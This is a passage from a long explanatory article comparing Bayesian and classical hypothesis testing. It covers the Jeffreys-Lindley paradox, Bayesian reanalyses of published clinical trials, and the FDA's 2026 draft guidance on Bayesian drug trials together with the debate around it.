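| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 60% | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 14.7 | 94% | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.05 | 146.5 | 99.3% | 3.72 |

With a million measurements, the average is only 0.002. That is somewhat surprising if θ is zero, but far more surprising if θ came from the alternative's prior, which gives a probability of less than 1% to effects within 0.01 of zero.

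Jeffreys noticed in 1939 that Bayesian and classical tests depend differently on sample size. Lindley made the conflict famous in 1957 as "a statistical paradox", and it is now called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, calculates that with 16,818 measurements and z = 1.96, a statistician could reject the hypothesis that the true value is zero at the 5% level and yet, starting from even odds, assign it a 95% probability.

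### The width of the alternative

Maurice Bartlett pointed out in the same year that Lindley had left out the width of the prior under the alternative. If its standard deviation is τ instead of 1, nτ² replaces n in the formula, so making the prior ten times as wide has the same effect as collecting a hundred times as much data. With 100 measurements and z = 1.96, the Bayes factor favours a difference if τ is below about 0.64 and zero if τ is larger. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) derives an equation for this flip-point and describes the reversal as more troubling than Lindley's conflict, because two Bayesians who agree on everything except τ can reach opposite conclusions. Sosa and colleagues show that a flat prior of unlimited width favours zero whatever the data.

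Bayes factors have a serious weakness when used to test an exact value of θ. Once the sample is large, doubling τ doubles the Bayes factor, and collecting more data doesn't reduce this effect. When estimating θ, a large sample usually makes a poor choice of τ matter little.

Bartlett suggested that τ might shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and David Cox later argued for this because people test a value only when the plausible alternatives are close to it. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) also removes the dependence on n, using priors that represent indifference to the sample size. If τ equals the standard error, the Bayes factor at z = 1.96 is 0.54 for every n. But the Bayes factor in favour of zero can then never exceed √2, so even a million measurements averaging exactly zero would be almost no evidence for zero. Because this prior depends on the planned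 sample size, it is also open to the same objection as the minimax rule's prior.

### Is the 5% level at fault?

Robert objects that the paradox holds z fixed, although z doesn't stay fixed as data accumulate. If θ is zero, z keeps varying around zero like any standard normal variable. If θ isn't zero, z grows without limit, and the p-value and the Bayes factor both fall towards zero. With enough data, the Bayes factor therefore favours the right hypothesis.

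A test at a fixed 5% level rejects a true hypothesis one time in twenty, however large the sample. With a million measurements, raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3.72 would cut the Type I error rate from 5% to 0.02%, and the test would still detect an effect of 0.01 practically every time. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) finds that the best threshold grows in proportion to √(log n), where n is the sample size, and concludes that the paradox isn't a deficiency of either framework. Neyman and Pearson left investigators to balance the two kinds of error, so they could have accepted a threshold that rises with the sample size. Robert complains that their theory gives no rule for how fast it should rise.

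A fixed significance level is therefore a poor choice for large samples, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, which also exists in small samples. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, gave an exact null hypothesis a prior probability of one half and looked for the prior on the other values that would count most heavily against the null. At z = 1.96, where the p-value is 0.05, the posterior probability of the null is at least 0.30 if that prior is symmetric and never increases with distance from the null value, at least 0.227 for any symmetric prior, and at least 0.128 for any prior. These bounds hold for every sample size. To get the posterior probability down to 0.05 with a symmetric prior, a Bayesian would have to give the null a prior probability of only 15%.

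Berger and Sellke also put this in terms of frequencies. An astronomer reviews a long record of tests in which half of the null hypotheses were true, and selects those with z between 1.96 and 2. At least 22% of the null hypotheses in this group will be true. The 5% error rate is still correct, but it is a share of all the tests of true null hypotheses, and the astronomer wanted to know what share of the null hypotheses in this group were true.

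### Is the spike realistic?

All these results depend on a prior that puts a spike of probability on the exact value being tested. If that value is the true one, the spike also violates the Bernstein-von Mises theorem's condition that the prior density be continuous at the true value.

Casella and Berger thought the spike was the real problem. They knew of few experimenters who wanted to conclude that "there is a difference"; most wanted to conclude that the new treatment is better. Suppose the hypothesis is that the effect is zero or less, with a prior probability of one half, which could be spread over zero and the negative values in many ways. If the sample average is positive, the arrangement most favourable to the hypothesis puts the whole half at exactly zero, the allowed value closest to that average. A spike at zero is therefore as biased towards the hypothesis as a prior can be.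 At z = 1.645, where the p-value is 0.05, the spike keeps the posterior probability of the hypothesis at 0.21 or more.

Berger and Sellke anticipated part of this. They accept that exact hypotheses are rarely realistic, with extrasensory perception as a possible exception, but argue that the spike only has to approximate a narrow range around zero. However, the range must be narrow compared with the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 measurements the standard error is 0.1, and a researcher might well think that the effect is probably much smaller. With a million it is 0.001, and few people studying a drug or a teaching method could claim to know that the effect is that close to zero. For most such work, Casella and Berger seem right that it is better to ask about the direction and size of the effect. James Berger himself wrote in 2003 that the schools disagree mainly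 about precise hypotheses and would often report similar numbers for one-sided ones.

A third explanation is that the two results don't conflict, because a p-value measures how badly the data fit zero, while a Bayes factor measures whether they fit zero better than a particular alternative. This is true, but a researcher still has to decide whether to announce an effect. Reporting an interval helps. With a million measurements and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.0039, and so does the credible interval under the alternative, so both statisticians can agree that any effect is tiny.

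### Five sigma

In particle physics, a spike at zero can reasonably describe what people believe. Cousins, a physicist, gives the example of the photon's mass, which most physicists think is exactly zero. Another example is the rate of a forbidden decay of a particle, the long-lived kaon, that an experiment looked for in the 1980s. Earlier work had excluded rates above about 10⁻⁸ per kaon, and the experiment aimed for a precision of 10⁻¹². Established physics allowed a rate of at most about 10⁻¹⁷. Cousins personally gave a new force about a 1% chance.

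With a prior 10,000 times as wide as the standard error, the formula above gives a Bayes factor in favour of no decay of roughly 110 at z = 3 and 3 at z = 4. The evidence doesn't clearly favour decay until z = 5, where the factor is about 27 to 1. A physicist who announced a new force at z = 3, where the one-sided p-value is 0.001, would probably be wrong.

Physicists commonly require z = 5, or "five sigma", before they claim a discovery. The one-sided p-value is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. By the same formula, a five-sigma result favours zero only if the prior is more than about 270,000 times as wide as the standard error, so this threshold removes most of the practical conflict. Physicists adopted it because their searches in the 1960s covered large numbers of histograms, and chance alone produced many bumps that looked like new particles. A strict threshold reduced these false alarms and gave some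 protection against mistakes in modelling the detector.

Cousins calls the universal five-sigma rule a myth and says that experienced physicists also weigh the size of the effect, their prior belief and the consequences of being wrong. This partly answers O'Hagan's question about the Higgs boson. Few physicists thought the particle extremely improbable, but the search had been long and famous, and Cousins thinks the consequences of a false announcement were an important part of the case for a high threshold.

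## What happens when both are applied to the same real studies?

Most real studies are larger than the one with twelve patients and far smaller than the one with a million measurements, where the two traditions disagreed most. Several groups of researchers have reanalysed published studies with Bayesian methods to see how often the choice of method changes the conclusion.

Yarnell, Abrams and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials in critical care*, applied both approaches to trials in intensive-care medicine, where Bayesian reanalyses of a few prominent trials had contradicted the original conclusions and caused controversy. They reanalysed 82 multicentre trials published in five journals between 2008 and 2018, all with death as the main outcome. For each trial they asked critical-care clinicians how small a reduction in deaths would still be worthwhile, and used the median answer. They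 called a trial positive if the probability of a reduction at least that large was above 50%. Their main prior was sceptical, centred on no effect. Taylor, Puxty and colleagues (2025) give the results in *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials*.

| | Bayesian positive | Bayesian negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical positive | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Classical negative | 7 | 71 | 78 |
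| Total | 9 | 73 | 82 |

The two verdicts matched in 73 of the 82 trials, or 89%. High agreement was likely because hardly any trials showed a benefit by either method. Two unrelated methods with the same totals would match in about 85% of trials by chance, and a method that called every trial negative would match the classical verdict in 78. At least one method found a benefit in 11 trials, but both did in only two.

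### What counts as positive

Many of the disagreements arise because the two rules have different criteria. The classical test requires an estimate too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance. When the posterior is symmetric, the 50% rule requires only that its centre be beyond the smallest worthwhile effect, even if there is considerable doubt that the true effect is.

Suppose that, in the example of the twelve patients, the doctors would switch treatments only if θ were at least 0.6. Nine successes are too few to reject equality at the 5% level, but under the uniform prior the probability that θ is above 0.6 is 83%, so the study is positive under the 50% rule. If only a θ of 0.75 were worth switching for, the probability would be 42% and the study would be negative. It would also be negative if the doctors kept the threshold of 0.6 but required a probability of 90%. The methods can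 also disagree in the opposite direction, as with the 635 successes in 1,200 from the previous section. That result is enough to reject equality, but the success rate is only 53% and there is practically no chance that θ is as high as 0.6.

The effects the clinicians considered worthwhile tended to be smaller than those the trials were designed to detect. A trial designed to detect a large reduction in deaths will often miss a smaller reduction that doctors would still want, so a "negative" result does not rule out the smaller one. Taylor and colleagues suggest that investigators may be too optimistic about their treatments, or may assume a large effect so that they can recruit fewer patients. They also doubt that "more probable than not" is always enough to recommend a treatment. That seems right, since it might be enough for a cheap and harmless treatment but not for one with serious side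 effects.

The choice of prior also affected the results. With an enthusiastic prior, 20 of the 78 classically negative trials became positive, compared with 7 under the sceptical one.

### Separating the prior from the question

These influences can be compared in an older study, *Bayesian statistical inference enhances the interpretation of contemporary randomized controlled trials*, in which Wijeysundera, Austin and colleagues (2009) reanalysed 88 trials published in four general medical journals in 2004. By the classical test, 39 were positive and 49 were not. They analysed each trial with three priors: one nearly flat, one sceptical and one enthusiastic. The sceptical prior was centred on no effect and gave a 5% probability to a benefit larger than the investigators had planned for. The enthusiastic prior was centred on the planned benefit and gave a 5% probability to no benefit. The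 table shows how many trials had a posterior probability that passed each threshold.

| Trials and question | Prior | Above 50% | Above 90% | Above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 negative trials: any benefit? | Sceptical | 31 | 7 | 0 |
| | Nearly flat | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| | Enthusiastic | 44 | 21 | 15 |
| 39 positive trials: the planned benefit? | Sceptical | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| | Nearly flat | 21 | 11 | 9 |
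| | Enthusiastic | 20 | 7 | 6 |

The question makes the largest difference. Under the nearly flat prior, 31 of the negative trials had more than a 50% probability of some benefit, but only one had more than a 50% probability of the planned benefit. All 39 positive trials had more than a 95% probability of some benefit, but only nine had that probability of the planned one. The threshold matters nearly as much, since raising it from 50% to 95% reduces the 31 negative trials to five. Changing the prior from sceptical to enthusiastic moves 13 to 15 of the negative trials, depending on the threshold. (The sceptical and nearly flat priors both give 31 because a prior centred on no effect can pull an estimate towards zero but not past it.)

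A single trial can therefore support very different-sounding statements. Wijeysundera and colleagues give the example of a trial that added paclitaxel to chemotherapy for relapsed ovarian cancer. The classical result was positive, with a hazard ratio of 0.81 and a p-value of 0.02. Under the sceptical prior, there is a 98% probability that paclitaxel lowers the death rate at all, a 78% probability that it lowers it by more than 10%, and only about a 2% probability that it lowers it by at least the 29% the investigators had planned for.

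Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, report a similar pattern in a larger collection. Of 169 classically negative outcomes, the probability that the new treatment was better exceeded 90% in 26 and 95% in 12. But these figures come from a flat prior, under which the probability of no benefit equals the one-sided p-value, so the 12 outcomes are those that favoured the treatment with a two-sided p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. The Bayesian analysis presents the same information more clearly.

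The size of the effect is more informative. Efthimiou and colleagues also examined 234 classically positive outcomes from cancer trials, and in 25 of them the treatment probably did not cut the hazard by as much as 20%. In one, adding cetuximab to chemotherapy for colorectal cancer improved survival with a p-value of 0.04. The probability of some improvement was 98%, but that of a hazard reduction of at least 20% was 8%, and the drug had considerable side effects. A trial of blinatumomab for childhood and young adult leukaemia narrowly missed significance, yet the probability of some improvement was 96% and that of a reduction of at least 20% was 74%. A doctor who looked only at significance would take the cetuximab result more seriously.

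A sceptical prior made little difference to these results. Among the 113 negative outcomes measured as ratios, the number with more than a 90% probability of benefit fell from 23 to 20. Efthimiou and colleagues call this prior strongly sceptical, but it has 95% of its probability between ratios of 0.41 and 2.42, so it gives a 31% probability to a reduction of a fifth or more. A real sceptic would give such a reduction a lower probability.

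A more strongly sceptical prior can change the answer, as Dong, Klassen and colleagues (2025) show in *The probability of reducing hospitalization rates for bronchiolitis with epinephrine and dexamethasone*. They reanalysed a Canadian trial of about 800 infants with this lung disease. Within a week, 34 of the roughly 200 infants given both drugs were admitted to hospital, compared with 53 of the roughly 200 given a placebo. Under all eight priors they tried, the probability that the combination reduces admissions at all was between 92% and 100%. The probability that it reduces them by at least 20% depended heavily on the prior. It was 94% under a strongly enthusiastic prior and 23% under a strongly sceptical one, which had put it at 6% before the data.

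The classical analysis of this trial used no prior, but it also produced two answers. The p-value was 0.02, or 0.07 after a correction for testing several treatments in one study, and statisticians disagree about whether a trial of this design needs the correction.

### Bayes factors for 35 fertility trials

The studies so far measured the probability of a benefit of some size. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead used Bayes factors to test whether the fertility treatments in 35 trials from four leading medical journals had any effect. They counted a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence for an effect and one below 1/3 as evidence for no effect. By this standard, 22 trials gave evidence for no effect, eight gave evidence for an effect and five were inconclusive.

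Gao and colleagues say that the two methods agreed in 30 of the 35 trials, but they count every non-significant p-value as a classical verdict of "no effect", which it isn't. Unlike a p-value, the Bayes factor can distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence. In one non-significant trial, of hysteroscopy (an examination of the womb) before IVF, the Bayes factor was 0.16, so the data were about six times as probable if the procedure made no difference. In another, of a lifestyle programme for obese infertile women, it was 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way.

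However, the figure of 22 depends on which effect sizes are considered likely under the alternative hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used a normal prior on the logarithm of the odds ratio (the odds of success with the treatment divided by the odds without it), with a standard deviation of 1. Its 95% range includes odds ratios as high as seven. They report that a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2 would not have changed any verdict, but their calculation seems to be faulty. In trials that found almost no difference, making the prior four times as wide should reduce the Bayes factor to about a quarter, yet the published factors hardly change.

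The normal formula from the previous section gives a rough correction. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about half of the 22 trials would become inconclusive. With a standard deviation of 0.2, which puts 95% of the probability on odds ratios between 0.68 and 1.48, all 22 would become inconclusive. The trials may well show that these treatments have no large effect, but they are much weaker evidence against a modest effect.

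The one outright conflict, a trial with a p-value of 0.0007 and a Bayes factor of 1.08, is also doubtful. Under Gao and colleagues' prior, a trial would need more than a million patients to produce both numbers, so they probably come from different outcome data. The conflict is therefore more likely to be an error, although Gao and colleagues attribute it to a difference between the methods.

### 855 tests in psychology

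In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology*, Wetzels, Matzke and colleagues (2011) made the largest comparison of p-values and Bayes factors covered here. They collected 855 t-tests, which compare averages, from 252 articles in the 2007 issues of two psychology journals, and calculated a Bayes factor for each with the same default prior. The p-value and the Bayes factor almost always favoured the same hypothesis but often differed on how strongly. Among the results with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 70% had a Bayes factor below 3, which Wetzels and colleagues call "anecdotal" evidence.

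In one experiment, ten people moved in a way stereotypical of overweight people and ten did not. All twenty then rated a stranger on traits from the same stereotype. The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.93 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. The two-sided p-value was 0.051. The Bayes factor was 1.56, which would raise the probability of a real effect from 50% to only 61%.

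The default prior is partly responsible for such low Bayes factors. It gives half its probability to differences of more than one standard deviation, although psychologists call 0.8 standard deviations large. A prior concentrated on smaller effects would often give more support to a modest effect. But the default prior can't be the full explanation, because Berger and Sellke's bounds imply that for normal data with a p-value of 0.05, the Bayes factor stays below 3 under any symmetric prior that never increases with distance from zero. Wetzels and colleagues are therefore right that a result just under 0.05 is weak evidence against an exact null hypothesis. For p-values closer to 0.01, the strength of the evidence depends more on the prior.

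A series of nine experiments tested whether people can sense the future, and eight gave statistically significant results. Most of the p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, and a Bayesian analysis of all nine experiments found about as much evidence against the ability as for it. The choice of method could therefore decide whether a reader concluded that the experiments had demonstrated precognition.

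### When the question is how large

The two approaches usually agree most closely when they estimate an effect rather than test it. Kazi (2025), in *From p-values to Bayes Factor*, compared them on two meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials. Both were of ways to prevent leaks after surgeons rejoin the bowel. One was of a drainage tube, and the other was of a fluorescent dye that shows whether the tissue has a good blood supply. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer leaks.

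| | Classical odds ratio and 95% interval | Bayesian odds ratio and 95% interval | P-value | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, 3 trials | 0.67 (0.39 to 1.16) | 0.72 (0.43 to 1.17) | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Dye, 6 trials | 0.59 (0.44 to 0.79) | 0.61 (0.44 to 0.84) | 0.0005 | 19 |

(Kazi prints 0.625 as the classical odds ratio for the dye, but the logarithm given beside it corresponds to 0.59.)

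A surgeon would learn practically the same thing from either set of estimates. The Bayesian estimates are slightly closer to 1 because the prior is centred on no effect and has half its probability between odds ratios of about 0.5 and 2, even though Kazi calls it non-informative. The measures of evidence appear to differ much more. If the odds of an effect are even to begin with, a Bayes factor of 19 leaves a 5% probability that the dye has no effect, which is a hundred times the p-value. Both results favour the dye, but a reader who mistook the p-value for the probability of no effect would be far too confident that the dye works.

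In each of these studies, a single group of researchers decided how to do the Bayesian analysis. In *Multiple Perspectives on Inference for Two Simple Statistical Scenarios*, van Dongen and colleagues (2019) instead gave four teams of statisticians the same two data sets, one comparing two proportions and the other measuring a correlation. Each team chose its own analysis and stated its conclusion in words. The teams used different frameworks and largely agreed in their conclusions, but still argued intensely about which framework was appropriate. Two simple data sets can't show how often statisticians would agree in general, but the result suggests that experts who explain their conclusions in words differ less than a comparison of "positive" and "negative" labels would imply.

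### What reanalysis can't settle

When a Bayesian and a classical analysis of the same trial disagree, nobody can tell which is right without knowing the true effect of the treatment. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because both use the same data. If the randomisation failed or the patients who dropped out were unusual, both can be wrong.

The published results may also exaggerate the effects. In Wijeysundera and colleagues' positive trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median reduction in risk was more than half, and eight of the 39 positive trials had stopped early. Trials stopped early because of a good result tend to overestimate the benefit, as do results published because they were significant. A flat prior does not correct for this, so the probabilities of benefit calculated with it may be too high.

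Researchers who already know the result can also choose a prior that gives the answer they want, and it needn't be an absurd one. For the twelve patients, a sceptic with a Beta(10, 10) prior ends up with a 48% probability that θ is above 0.6. With a Beta(9, 9) prior, the probability is 51%. Both priors are reasonable, and no reader could say which was right, but they lead to opposite verdicts under the 50% rule. Taylor and colleagues note that readers may suspect researchers who reanalyse a negative trial of wanting a second chance at a positive result.

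Yarnell and colleagues reduced this danger by settling their methods in advance, using a sceptical prior for the main comparison and including trials systematically rather than picking a few. Wijeysundera and colleagues set their priors by a fixed rule, which also helps, but the rule makes the sceptical prior wider, and so weaker, when a trial's investigators planned for a larger benefit. Dong and colleagues' analysis was unplanned, so they showed results under a range of priors, including three based on earlier trials. Under those three, the probability of at least a 20% reduction in admissions ranged from 63% to 82%, depending on how much weight they gave the earlier patients.

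A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use the results of later, much larger trials of the same treatments to check whether the probabilities from such reanalyses were well calibrated.

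## What does a drug regulator demand of a Bayesian trial?

The researchers who reanalysed those trials could look up the results before choosing their priors, but a drug regulator can insist on seeing the prior before the first patient enrols. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials of drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that allows for both traditions. The agency had issued similar guidance for medical devices, as a draft in 2006 and in final form in 2010, according to *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings* (2011). Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* reports that the drug industry wanted an equivalent so that companies would know what to expect, and that the FDA promised one in 2022.

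The guidance makes recommendations rather than rules, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing*, a paper from October 2026, still refers to the draft.

### The success criterion

The sponsor (the company or institution behind a trial) has to state beforehand what result would count as success. In a classical trial, this is usually a test with a one-sided Type I error rate of 0.025. In a Bayesian trial, the usual form is

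Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the effect it must exceed to count as beneficial, and c is the probability that the posterior must give to such an effect. Yarnell and colleagues used a rule of this kind for their intensive-care trials, with c at 50%.

For the twelve patients, d could be θ − 0.5, with a at 0 and c at 0.975. Under the uniform prior, nine successes give a probability of 95.4%, so the trial fails. Ten successes give 98.9%, and it succeeds.

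The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c. One is to match a Type I error rate. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better than its comparator, the sponsor sets a to zero and adjusts c until a drug with no effect would succeed at most 2.5% of the time. With twelve patients, this means requiring at least ten successes, which happens 1.9% of the time if θ is 0.5. Under the uniform prior, any c from 0.954 to 0.988 sets that requirement. In a complicated trial, the sponsor finds c by simulating many trials. The FDA considers this approach suitable when the prior adds no outside information, or when the sponsor uses Bayesian calculations mainly to run a design that adapts as results come in.

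In the 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine, for example, the unknown quantity was the share of Covid cases that occurred in the vaccine group. The two groups were equal in size, so this share would be 0.5 if the vaccine did nothing and 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, if it prevented 30% of cases. The companies had to show an efficacy above 30%, so a was 30%. At the final analysis c was 98.6%, which kept the overall Type I error rate within 2.5%. The prior was Beta(0.7, 1), which has a mean of 0.41 and carries less information than two cases would.

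Of the 170 cases in the final analysis, 8 were in the vaccine group. Adding these counts to the prior gives a Beta(8.7, 163) posterior, with almost all its probability below 0.41. The estimated efficacy was 95%, and no reasonable prior could have changed the conclusion. The FDA official John Scott told Undark that a classical analysis would have worked too, but the Bayesian one was easier to interpret.

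Another way to set the criterion is to interpret the posterior probability directly. A 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% probability that the drug doesn't work, provided the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial. The sponsor and the FDA then decide whether 2% is small enough for the disease in question. This approach suits trials that borrow data from other sources.

The last approach weighs benefit against risk. A drug with serious side effects might need a higher a, so that success implies a benefit large enough to justify them. A sponsor can also put numbers on the harm of each mistake and minimise the expected harm. If approving a useless drug is 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best rule is to approve when the probability of benefit exceeds 19/20, or 95%. A c of 0.975 implies that approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad. That ratio might be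 reasonable for another painkiller, but it is hard to defend for the first treatment for a fatal disease.

*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that most successful Bayesian submissions so far have matched a Type I error rate. Frank Harrell, who advises the FDA and gave input on the guidance, objects to tying Bayesian decisions to classical error rates. According to Ji, Harrell thinks this causes confusion because decision makers need the probability that the drug works.

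### Type I error and informative priors

With the optimistic Beta(15, 5) prior from earlier and c at 0.975, seven successes in twelve are enough for the trial to succeed. If θ were 0.5, that would happen 39% of the time. To bring this below 2.5%, the doctors would have to raise c to about 0.999. The trial would then need ten successes, the same number as under the uniform prior, so the optimistic prior would no longer make success easier.

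In the table, a false success is a successful trial of a treatment whose θ is below 0.5. The doctors analyse the data with the optimistic prior throughout, but the last two columns are based on different assumptions about the distribution of the true values of θ.

| Threshold c | Successes needed | Type I error rate | Chance of success, averaged over the optimistic prior | False successes if the optimistic prior is right | False successes if the sceptical prior is right |
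|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 7 | 39% | 90% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1.9% | 43% | 0.02% | 6% |

If the optimistic prior is right, useless treatments are so rare that hardly any successes are false, even with a Type I error rate of 39%. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* distinguishes the chance of a positive result when there is no effect from the chance that a positive result is wrong. A regulator deciding on one drug mainly wants the second probability, which can't be calculated without a prior.

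The FDA therefore advises against using the Type I error rate to measure how much a prior influences a trial. It argues that a sponsor who borrows information assumes it is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the borrowing by what would happen if the drug had no effect. It adds that some methods limit the damage by borrowing less when the new data conflict with the old. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, agree with this position and call it a major break with the past. They also see the logic of still controlling Type I error when the prior is uninformative, since the analysis then works much like a classical one.

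The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks, because a regulator can ask what would happen if the drug did nothing without believing that it does nothing. The question tests how the trial would perform if the sponsor's prior were wrong, and the results in the table are alarming. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, suggest that someone worried about wrong assumptions might do better to change the model of the data than to adjust the test. That is sensible when one knows which assumption is doubtful.

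The FDA asks for much of this information anyway. It asks sponsors to simulate their trial under a range of true effects, including no effect, and under pessimistic priors as well as their own. A reviewer would therefore still see the 39%, but would not judge the design on that figure alone.

The choice of prior for these simulations matters a great deal, as the last two columns of the table show. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) finds that investigators who evaluate a design under their own prior, even a weakly informative one, will calculate a very low risk of error. It also finds that checking the data more often makes a declaration of success less informative, even to a reviewer who shares the investigator's prior, and that the loss is greater for a more sceptical reviewer. This is consistent with the Bayesian claim that the posterior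 stays valid however often one looks. If the prior is right and c is 0.975, every success still has at least a 97.5% probability of being real. Success is less informative with frequent looks because trials stop soon after reaching the threshold, whereas with one look at the end many pass it by a wide margin.

### What a prior has to show

A sponsor who wants to borrow outside information has to explain why a trial without it isn't practical, and why the information is relevant. Most such proposals so far have concerned children or rare diseases. The FDA looks at whether the earlier patients were similar, whether the earlier studies measured the same outcome in the same way, and whether medical care has changed since. For example, type 2 diabetes progresses differently in children and adults, but FDA reviewers judged the underlying disease similar enough to borrow adult data in supporting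 analyses of the drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin.

The FDA prefers records of individual patients to published averages, because reviewers can then adjust for differences between the groups. It also considers borrowing the result of a randomised comparison safer than borrowing only a control group. If patients in general now do better than they did during an old trial, the old control group's success rate would be out of date, but the difference between the trial's two groups may still apply.

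Sponsors should set the rules for choosing sources of prior information before they search for them, and explain why they left any source out. They must also include evidence that the drug may not work. The FDA notes that it can help to decide how to borrow information from a trial before seeing that trial's results. Such rules make it harder to choose a prior for the result it would produce.

The sponsor then usually has to discount the outside data. Suppose the twelve patients are children, and 70 of 100 adults did better on the new treatment in an earlier trial. A power prior raises the adults' likelihood to a power δ between 0 and 1:

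prior for the children ∝ θ^(70δ) × (1 − θ)^(30δ)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and the starting point before the adult trial is a uniform prior. This is a Beta(1 + 70δ, 1 + 30δ) distribution, so each adult counts as δ of a child.

| δ | Adults count as | Probability of benefit before the children's trial | After 9 of 12 children do better | After 3 of 12 do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no children | 50% | 95.4% | 4.6% |
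| 0.1 | 10 children | 88.7% | 98.3% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 50 children | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 | 100 children | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With the adult data undiscounted, the treatment would pass a threshold of 97.5% even if three quarters of the children did no better on it. The FDA gives this as a reason for discounting, since the adult data would often meet the success criterion by themselves and outweigh the children's results. With δ at 0.1, the adult data turn failure into success when nine children do better, but not when only three do.

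The adult data don't determine δ, though. A power prior also borrows the same amount no matter how badly the two sets of data conflict. The FDA says that methods that respond to conflict, such as mixture priors, often perform better, but they give the sponsor more settings to justify. *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* argues that the vague part of a mixture prior also affects the result and is hard to justify scientifically. It proposes a method without that part, in which the outside data can never receive more than their starting weight.

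The FDA gives expert elicitation a small role. It lists experts' consensus opinions among the possible sources for a prior. It also says that formal elicitation may sometimes help to decide how much to borrow from existing data, but that sponsors should consult the agency first and fix the procedure in advance. Its emphasis is on judging how relevant existing data are, whereas in the MYPAN trial specialists' opinions about remission rates were a main source of the prior.

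Finally, the sponsor has to report how much the prior influenced the result. The FDA suggests giving the prior's effective sample size and the effect that the prior alone would predict, and repeating the analysis with different amounts of borrowing. It doesn't prescribe particular diagnostics or software for this, as *bayprior* (2026) points out.

### Rebyota

The FDA's main example of borrowing data from an earlier trial is Rebyota, which transfers gut microbes from donors to prevent repeated infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea after antibiotics. Its final-stage trial compared it with a placebo, and the primary analysis used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier, smaller placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

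In the final-stage trial alone, 126 of 177 patients on Rebyota avoided another infection for eight weeks, compared with 53 of 85 on the placebo. With flat priors, these results give a probability of about 92% that Rebyota is better, which would be below the usual standard. The combined analysis estimated success rates of 70.6% for Rebyota and 57.5% for the placebo, and gave a probability of 99.1%. The FDA approved the product in 2022.

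The borrowed data therefore mattered here, unlike the prior in the vaccine trial. There was good reason to use them, because they came from a randomised comparison of the same product with a placebo. But companies usually run a large trial only after encouraging results from a small one, and such results tend to exaggerate the benefit. A prior centred on an exaggerated result is too optimistic, and discounting that only widens the prior doesn't move its centre.

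### The debate in 2026

The medical journal JAMA published three comments on the draft. J. Jack Lee, Harrell, Lisa LaVange and David Spiegelhalter supported it, arguing that a Bayesian analysis directly answers whether a drug works. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek also supported it, provided that sponsors state the prior clearly and readers can assess its influence on the result.

Gelman discusses the other two comments in a blog post, *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*. He agrees with most of what Lee and colleagues say, but where they ask whether a drug works, he would ask how large its average effect is, because the effect varies between people and situations. He also objects to the phrase "prior belief". He and his co-authors prefer the FDA's description of the prior as pre-study information.

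The third comment was by Scott Evans, Thomas Fleming, Holly Janes and Lori Dodd, who have long experience of clinical trials. They accept that Bayesian methods have been useful in some settings but fear that these methods can compromise standards of evidence. Gelman agrees with four of their five key points, including the need for openness and for showing a classical analysis, or one with an uninformative prior, alongside any that uses an informative prior. He disagrees with the other point, which contains three concerns.

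One objection to Bayesian methods is that they give up the benefits of randomisation. Gelman says this is wrong, because randomisation justifies the likelihood in a Bayesian analysis. He is right about a randomised trial with a prior on the treatment's effect. But the objection is justified when a sponsor adds patients from an old study to the control group, because those patients were not randomly assigned to go without the drug. The FDA's preference for borrowing randomised comparisons reflects this concern.

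Scott Evans and colleagues also fear a loss of objectivity if sponsors or investigators supply their own priors. Gelman concedes that a bad prior can produce a bad posterior and says this is why openness matters. A reader of the post replied that the real problem is a conflict of interest and the regulator should tell the company which prior to use. Gelman thinks companies may choose the prior if they justify it, since they already choose the model for the data and the effect size used to plan the trial. The comparison with planning is not very reassuring, because an optimistic effect size doesn't change the p-value, but an optimistic prior directly raises the probability of success.

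Their remaining concern is that Bayesian conclusions rely on strong assumptions that sometimes can't be verified. Gelman accepts the additional assumptions but replies that priors are based on evidence too. He thinks a large trial with good measurements and few dropouts hardly needs Bayesian methods, and that the extra assumptions are worth making when the data are noisy or biased, or when the question concerns a small group of patients. This is a good defence of using a prior in such cases, although they are also the cases in which the trial can do least to correct a wrong prior.

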